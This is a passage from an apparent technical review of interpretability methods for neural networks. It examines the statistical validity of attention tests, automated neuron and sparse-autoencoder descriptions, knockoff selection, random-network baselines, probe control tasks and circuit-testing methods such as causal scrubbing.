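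A decision can also depend on a region that is not significant. For example, a network may call a scan healthy because one region looks normal. If the signal there matches the reference image, the null hypothesis is true and the test should not reject it. Changing the region could still change the diagnosis.

The theorems don't support Shiraishi and colleagues' claim that their test for vision transformers makes attention reliable evidence about the model's decision-making. They also don't support Nishino and colleagues' conclusion that their p-values ensure that the highlighted nodes reflect meaningful contributions. To test whether a decision depends on a region, we have to change the region and run the network again, as Burns and colleagues did. In *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, Chung and Laletin (2026) study the uncertainty of the attention scores, but a precisely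 measured score doesn't show that the decision depends on the region either.

The selective test is the right one when a researcher uses the network to search for something in the data. In the brain recordings, Nishino and colleagues wanted to find where and when a visual stimulus shifts the voltage. That is a question about the brain, so it doesn't matter whether the network's classification depends on the highlighted nodes. A pathologist could also use the test to decide which highlighted patches to examine first, though a patch that isn't significant may still contain cancer.

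Nishino and colleagues stress that the guarantee on the type I error rate makes no assumptions about how the network was trained. With a poor network, or even one with random weights, the highlighted regions would be less useful and the test would find fewer real differences, but the type I error rate would still be 5%. A small p-value is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

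The guarantee also covers only one region at a time, and only if the map and threshold are fixed in advance. A pathologist who tests hundreds of patches still needs to correct for multiple testing. If she tries several thresholds and reports the region with the smallest p-value, she is double dipping again, because the calculation accounts for the network's selection of the region but not for her choice of threshold.

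## How often is the description of a neuron or learned feature wrong?

Researchers usually describe a neuron by finding the excerpts that activate it most strongly and summarising what they have in common. In 2023, OpenAI automated this for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, by having GPT-4 write the descriptions. To score each description, OpenAI had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activation on each token of ten excerpts, then calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested some of the best-scoring descriptions on new text and found many errors.

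### Two kinds of error

Huang and colleagues treat a description such as "days of the week" as a prediction that the neuron fires (has a positive activation) on text that mentions a day of the week and on nothing else. They call it a type I error if the neuron does not fire on text the description covers, such as "Thursday", and a type II error if it fires on other text, such as "pizza". This fits the usual definitions if the null hypothesis for each piece of text is "the neuron does not fire here" and the tester rejects it whenever the description covers the text.

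Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were the top 0.6% of all neurons. For each sampled neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and to write a sentence around each. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the description covered them.

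On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of the examples its description covered, so 36% of the predicted firings were false. The description covered only 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired, which means its sensitivity was 50%. The 36% is a share of the predictions, like the FDR. The test can't measure the type I error rate, which is a share of all the texts on which the neuron is silent, because it did not sample those texts. Both the 36% and the sensitivity depend on how the researchers chose the examples, so the rates in ordinary text could differ.

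The errors often had a pattern. One neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not fire on days that did not follow "on". A neuron described as responding to small or minor changes responded about as strongly to major ones. Huang and colleagues read 100 descriptions with type II errors and found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of its description in this way. Most often, the neuron responded to a coherent concept unrelated to the description, which suggests that the description covered only one of the neuron's several concepts.

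Whether something counts as an error can also depend on how one reads the description. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on "mozzarella". Huang and colleagues left out sentences they found ambiguous.

The original scores missed these errors because each was based on ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong for one of the two years. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new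 test. However, the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

### Does the neuron carry the concept?

A description can be right about when a neuron fires even if the network doesn't use the neuron to represent the concept. Huang and colleagues therefore added a test based on activation patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. To test a neuron described as "years", the tester runs the 2023 prompt but gives the neuron the value it had on the 2000 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

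Huang and colleagues built tasks like this for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. The test requires one neuron to carry the whole concept, so a neuron could fail it and still have some effect on the model's behaviour.

They therefore also changed groups of neurons together. They chose the groups at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did about as well as random neurons. For numbers, the neurons chosen by description did better than random neurons, but still far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that most closely tracked the concept accounted for 80%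 of the effect.

The method that chose neurons by their activations on the test prompts had an advantage. But the descriptions barely beat a random choice of neurons, which had no such advantage.

### Descriptions of SAE latents

Researchers now use language models to describe SAE latents too. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested such descriptions on a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates one layer of a network. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. The descriptions had a specificity of about 80%, meaning they correctly predicted that a latent was inactive in about 80% of the cases where it was. Someone relying on them would therefore wrongly expect about 6,500 inactive latents to be active. Even if they also identified all 32 active latents, more than 99% of the latents they expected to be active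 would be inactive. A specificity of 99% would still give about ten times as many false positives as there are active latents.

Paulo and Belrose also replaced the activations of the latents in one layer of a small language model with values that a larger model, Llama 3 8B, predicted from the latents' descriptions. Even after they adjusted the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be, the small model predicted text about as badly as when they set the layer's output to zero. Llama may have caused some of the errors, since a better model might have predicted the activations more accurately from the same descriptions.

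A prediction can also fail because the latent itself is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Among 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less.

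With only ten passages per latent, some low scores could be due to chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less, but almost none would score 0.2 or less. The passages seem to have been fair tests, since human raters judged 79% of those that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. However, Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they first sampled, because those latents were too rare or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The results may not hold for the excluded latents.

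One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific latent can fire in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra latent does.

Descriptions can also be too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that descriptions of latents tend to have this problem. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the example of a feature described as "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", so most sentences about belts don't activate it. They also found many neurons whose descriptions had high simulation scores even though the neurons responded strongly to unrelated text.

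### Scores that do not depend on the description

A scoring method can also give a description a high score for the wrong reason. In a common method called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. In over 90% of the excerpts that activated a latent, the strongest activation was on the centre token.

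A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and some of the positions are uncertain. A rule that uses only the number of marks is unaffected by this uncertainty, and it reached 0.969.

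OpenAI's neuron scores have a similar weakness, because its files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first. For 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

The language models may not have exploited these patterns. In the few fuzzing examples that could show whether they did, they rarely followed the centre token. But if a rule can get the same score without the description, the score is weak evidence that the description is right.

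Chen recommends comparing each score with the best such rule and with the score after shuffling the descriptions among the latents. The null hypothesis for the shuffled comparison is that a latent's own description predicts its activations no better than another latent's. On excerpts cut at random positions, one scoring model achieved an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions of these 49 latents therefore contained real information about their activations, but far from enough to predict them accurately.

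### Selecting latents with knockoffs

A researcher may want to find only the latents related to a concept such as sentiment, rather than describe every latent. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tries to control the false discovery rate of such a search with Model-X knockoffs. The One-Shot Feature Test takes its threshold from the same method.

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, through the small language model Pythia-70M. An SAE at layer 3 had 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

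The method generates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, with its own value for every sentence. Swapping any of the latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also add no information about the labels beyond what the latents contain, which is guaranteed if we generate them without looking at the labels.

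Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution. For a single latent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula is

knockoff = (1 − s) × latent + normal noise with variance 2s − s².

The knockoff then also has variance 1, and its correlation with the latent is 1 − *s*. With many latents, the formula uses all their covariances, so each knockoff has the same relationship to the other latents as its original does.

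Next, Enkhbayar trains a logistic regression to predict the label from the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The statistic for latent *j* is

W_j = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

The null hypothesis is that the latent adds no information about the label once the other latents are known. If so, the latent is no more useful in the regression than its knockoff, and *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. Enkhbayar can therefore apply the threshold rule of the One-Shot Feature Test to *W*, with a target FDR of 10%. The rule compares the number of large negative values with the number of large positive ones.

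The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents reached it. At most 11 latents can have had a *W* of −0.158 or less, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 10%.

### How reliable is the selection?

Enkhbayar says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives. But the false discovery rate is an average over repeated analyses, so the share of false positives in any one analysis can be higher. Enkhbayar reports the result for one random set of knockoffs, and another set could lead to a different selection.

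The guarantee also requires modeling the latents' distribution correctly. Enkhbayar says that the method doesn't assume normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of this way of generating them. Latents are never negative and are usually zero. The latent with the third-highest *W* is active on 5.2% of sentences and exactly zero on the rest. Its knockoff contains normal noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Swapping the two therefore changes their joint distribution, so the proof no longer applies.

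The true FDR may still be near 10%, because the knockoffs roughly match the latents' means and correlations, and the regression may depend mainly on those. One could check this by generating artificial labels from a known subset of real latents and counting the false selections, but Enkhbayar doesn't report such a check.

As evidence that the latents carry real information, Enkhbayar reports a classification accuracy of 77.4% on the training sentences, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper attributes this figure in one place to a classifier that uses only the 129 selected latents, and in another to one that uses all 512 latents and their knockoffs. An ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs of pure noise would label about 72% of the 4,096 training sentences correctly, and one with 129 would label about 57% correctly. The penalty would reduce this overfitting,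 but only accuracy on new sentences could show how much of the 77.4% is due to it.

The average *W* of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute *W* of the rest. The ratio is this high partly because selection was based on *W*. If we drew the 512 values from a normal distribution centred on zero and selected the top quarter, the ratio would still be about 2.

Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of latents not selected represent noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. The test may select neither of two latents that both respond to praise, because each may add little once the other is known. A latent that tracks grammar may be meaningful but unrelated to sentiment. The test may also lack power, because Enkhbayar uses the same *s* for every latent and has to keep it small if any combination of latents barely varies. The knockoffs of more variable latents are then almost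 identical to their originals, so the regression can't easily tell them apart.

Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative *W* as misleading. But about half of the latents for which the null is true should have a negative *W*, and the method uses these negative values to estimate the number of false findings.

### Testing whether the network uses a latent

People assigned the sentiment labels, and the logistic regression learned to predict them. Pythia-70M did not classify the reviews. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a latent's association with the label does not show that it has any causal importance.

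In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Of 24,576 latents, the one most strongly associated with failure had the description "cryptographic keys", with a score of 96 out of 100. That description was too narrow, since the latent fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", meaning ordinary keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object, and the association was highly significant even after correction for all 24,576 tests. But removing the latent's contribution did not prevent the failures, and the model got two of the 45 right instead of three.

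Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that association generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text produces only certain combinations of activations. Two networks can give the same outputs for all of these but respond differently when a researcher pushes the activations in a new direction.

Guo and colleagues also compared predictions with real interventions in four language models. When removing a single latent changed the output, a regression on the latent's activity predicted the right sign in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the network's gradients. The regression did so poorly partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no effect for latents that fired only earlier, and they counted those predictions as wrong. Using gradients to choose which latents to test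 takes little compute, but gradients become unreliable for large changes.

To test whether Pythia-70M uses one of the 129 latents for sentiment, we need an output that should depend on sentiment, such as how much more likely the model is to produce "good" than "bad" after a review followed by "The film was". The null hypothesis is that removing the latent's contribution shifts this difference no more than removing a comparable latent unrelated to sentiment. The test must use new reviews, since reusing the ones from selection would be double dipping. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses separate data in this way and compares each latent with three others of similar average activation. With 129 latents to test, we also need to correct for multiple testing.

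In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera combines interventions with FDR control. The test removes a latent, compares the outputs with and without it, and accumulates evidence so that the researcher can stop at any time, as in the betting tests for concepts. On a task where GPT-2 small chooses between two names, the test selected six of 89 candidates at an FDR of 5%, while knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none. If Khera used the same 5% target for the knockoffs, this comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the copies, because at that target the threshold rule must select either at least 20 latents or none.

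Larger experiments show that some kinds of latent do affect the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed these latents one at a time and measured how the model's score for that word changed. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, the average score fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers after correction for multiple testing. Because these are averages for each layer, they don't show that every latent affects the output.

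The effect also depended on the SAE. For one family, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a sign that other latents carry the same information.

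## Would the same method find an explanation in a random network?

A finding about a trained network is much less informative if the same analysis produces it in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and repeating the analysis.

### The dead salmon

The best-known example of such a check comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

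Noise alone would push about eight of 8,064 voxels past this threshold on average, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no voxels remained significant, even with the permitted error rate raised to 25%. In the journal version, they report that about a quarter of the relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 lacked this correction.

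### A random network that "detects" sentiment

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave it random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

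Correcting for multiple comparisons removes nearly all correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't remove the probe's success, because that did not come from picking the best of many tests.

The probe succeeds because a random network, unlike the salmon, has information about what the researchers showed it. The network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different lists of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on its words. A probe can then learn from labelled examples which averages go with praise. The null hypothesis "the activations are independent of sentiment" is therefore false for this network, and rejecting it is correct, but this does not show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

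### Ranking the trained network among random ones

A claim about learning needs a different null hypothesis, that the trained network scores no higher than a random one would. Méloux and colleagues test it in four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights.
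3. Repeat the whole analysis on each of them, including training a new probe.
4. Count the *b* random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute p = (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1).

The p-value is valid only if the researcher repeats the whole analysis on each random network. If she reports the best of 12 layers in the trained network, she must compare it with the best of 12 layers in each random network. Otherwise the trained network gets 12 chances to score well and each random network gets only one.

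Méloux and colleagues first applied the test to sentiment, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A layer had to beat at least 96 of the 100 random networks to reach p ≤ 0.05. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a larger sample of sentences might have made it significant.

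In the second experiment, probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, but this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

The third experiment used Pythia-160M, another small language model, and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations on its name. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network this small difference still amounted to about 25 standard deviations,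 because the results from the random networks barely differed from one another.

### How many random networks are enough?

With *B* random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). Twenty networks can therefore bring p down to 0.048, which is enough to test one claim at the 0.05 level. Screening the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which requires about 2,880 random networks. Even the 12 layers of BERT would require 239, so with 100 random networks no layer could pass the correction.

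An option that takes less compute is to record only the highest score among the 144 heads of each random network, and compare every head of the trained network with those highest scores. A head that beats all 20 has a p-value of 0.048, which already accounts for the 144 tests. This test has lower power, because each head has to beat the highest-scoring head in nearly every random network.

Many published comparisons use just one random network for each trained one. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/2, so such a comparison can reveal a large difference or a surprising similarity, but it isn't a significance test.

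### Saliency maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when the model's weights do. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed. Maps made with guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. These maps can't help anyone find a fault in the model. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

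For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. This happens because the method multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the image shows through whatever the slopes are.

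In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for over 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the shape of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a method works. Plain gradients pass, yet Bilodeau and colleagues found that using them to predict a network's behaviour near an input did not reliably beat guessing. Failing the checks is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images with two objects, using networks trained to recognise only one of them. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from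 those of a random network. In a photograph with a single object, a map may highlight that object in the trained network because it determines the label, and in the random network because it has the strongest edges.

### Random labels for probes

For probes, researchers can randomise the labels instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

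On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network, which is more flexible, was only 0.1 points better at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe.

Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an untrained network that received the same word representations as ELMo's layers:

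| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real tags, which alone is little evidence that training added anything to that layer. But results on the random tags show that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies less on word identity there and more on something ELMo learned about parts of speech. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

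The difference between the two accuracies can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the paper, but other experiments there pointed to the opposite conclusion. The control task is based on the assumption that the network's representations can't help with random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* questions that assumption.

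### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

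The scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest ones. Heap and colleagues also ran trained networks in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the embedding no longer identified the word. Scores then fell close to chance, so high scores depended on each token having the same embedding each time, but they did not require trained layers.

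Most latents in the random copies responded to one or a few words. One fired on "small" in phrases such as "small dogs", and its description began "Adjectives describing size". It is easy to describe a latent like this and to predict when it will fire.

An SAE can find such latents because a random layer preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of two directions from a large set, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives a₁(*W*f₁) + a₂(*W*f₂), which is a sum of two new directions with the same coefficients. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in random transformers.

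Unlike the average description score, the spread of each latent's activation across different tokens does separate the trained networks from the random copies. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, while it generally stayed lower in the random copies. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

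In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In their best-performing baseline, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This baseline did about as well as ordinary SAEs on description accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72).

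This baseline is only partly random. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. A purely random direction in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with that feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance the SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. Accuracy at predicting concepts from a single latent hardly fell. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

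Other methods score much higher on trained networks than on random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a network's raw activations, without an SAE. Across three language models, its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained networks and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones, where 0.50 is chance. None of the 175 features reached the 0.75 cutoff in two of the random networks, and 11 did in the third. The separation is clear, though there was only one random network per model.

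Repeating an SAE analysis on many random networks takes a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU, so training SAEs on a single layer of 20 comparison networks would take about ten days at that rate.

### Which comparison suits which claim?

Méloux and colleagues list several kinds of null and ask researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question:

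| Comparison | What stays the same | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The activations contain information about the property |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training improved the score |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The inputs and the embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | All the other weights | What that block learned matters |
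| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons are special |
| Earlier checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training improved the score |

The random BERT beats shuffled labels, so beating shuffled labels can't support a claim about learning. A rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons. Linear probes usually work equally well on these mixtures, so rotations aren't useful for testing them. Rotations are useful for testing the claim that single neurons represent concepts, because if the claim is true, real neurons should match concepts better than mixtures do. Twenty checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, but the p-value formula requires something closer to 20 separate runs.

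The result also depends on how the weights are randomised. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, copies of the network with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights behaved more like the trained network than a copy with the original starting weights did. A researcher who compares only with the starting weights may therefore attribute to learning an effect that comes from the size of the weights.

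*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe can achieve from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, so they could tell successful activations from unsuccessful ones at the same position.

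For circuits, a researcher can also keep the trained network and compare the proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size.

### Is a random network too hard to beat, or too easy?

A random network can be too strict a baseline because it preserves so much of its input. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can identify most tags from any network that keeps words distinct. Méloux and colleagues warn that the layers of BERT that failed their test may still contain information about parts of speech, because the test measures only what those layers add. They suggest testing for a property that a probe can't read from the words themselves. Another option is to give the probe less training data. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which trained networks did much better than untrained ones when the probe had fewer examples from which to memorise words.

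A random network can also be too easy to beat, because training changes a network in many ways and any of them might raise the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brain activity, calls its random networks "a matched reference, not a permutation null". In a permutation test, shuffling the labels makes the null hypothesis true by construction. Trained weights are already known to differ from random ones, so a small p-value shows only that the difference affects the score.

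*Language, Not Code Abstraction* mainly compares networks trained on simple stories with networks trained the same way on computer code. If the story-trained networks match the brain recordings better, the content of the training data is a much more likely explanation than training in general. Someone who claims that a network learned about sentiment from film reviews could likewise compare it with networks trained for just as long on text without opinions.

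Méloux and colleagues call removing dead-salmon results "a very low bar" because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all score better than any explanation of a random network.

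## Can a test show that a circuit explains a behaviour?

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that one part of a trained network carries out a behaviour, and often also specifies what each component in that part computes. Comparing the whole network with random ones can't test either claim. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a way to test both.

### Causal scrubbing

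Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether at least one of the first two is above 3. A researcher claims that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C doesn't matter. If she is right about A, its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. If she is right about C, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

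Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each activation with one from a random input for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Redwood Research reports the share of performance that remains, where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is the performance we get by shuffling the right answers among the inputs.

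The replacements come from real inputs because the claim is that C's activation carries no relevant information. Setting C to zero would test a different claim, that the network works without C, and could also harm performance just because C never outputs zero in normal use.

For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, two versions of the researchers' hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the most specific version recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, the simple two-head account of induction, which is how models continue repeated sequences, recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let information flow through more paths, and it recovered 86%. Because they made this revision in response to the score, a fair test of the final version would need new text.

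These percentages come with no null hypothesis or error rate. If a hypothesis had to recover 100%, all the hypotheses above would fail, and Redwood Research gives no lower threshold. A wrong hypothesis can also score well. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one a component detects. If some components suppress the behaviour, a hypothesis that leaves them out recovers extra performance, which can hide the loss from another omission. One author later wrote that the method's core contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that work a few months later.

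### Three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) states explicit null hypotheses for circuits. It treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. The MLP layers process each position in the text separately. Each edge carries the output of one node into another, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. Researchers run a circuit by replacing the values on all edges outside it, and knock it out by replacing only the values on its own edges.

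Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement values. Symmetric token replacement takes them from a similar sentence that lacks the crucial information. For example, after "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. The similar sentence replaces 1973 with 1901, so almost any number would be acceptable.

Each task has a score, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. In the equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test statistic is how far the observed share is from one half. Rejecting the null means that the circuit and the model do not perform equally well, so a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject it.

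In the independence test, the researcher knocks out the circuit and scores what remains of the model. The null hypothesis is that these scores are independent of the full model's scores across inputs. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the model's scores that give a larger HSIC. Rejecting the null means the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task, so a circuit again passes if the test does not reject.

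The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The researcher removes one edge from the circuit and measures the average change in score. To judge whether this change is large, she needs to compare it with the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, but she doesn't yet know which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore create "inflated" circuits by adding a random path from the input to the output, which introduces at least one new edge. They then remove one of the new edges and use the resulting change as a reference, assuming that the random path contributes nothing. They drew 10,000 reference edges for the two largest circuits and 1,000 for each of the others.

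For each edge, the null hypothesis is that in over 90% of comparisons, removing the edge changes the score more than removing a reference edge does. The test statistic is the observed share of comparisons in which this happens. Rejecting the null means that the edge is unnecessary. A circuit passes if the test doesn't reject the null for any of its edges after a Bonferroni correction.

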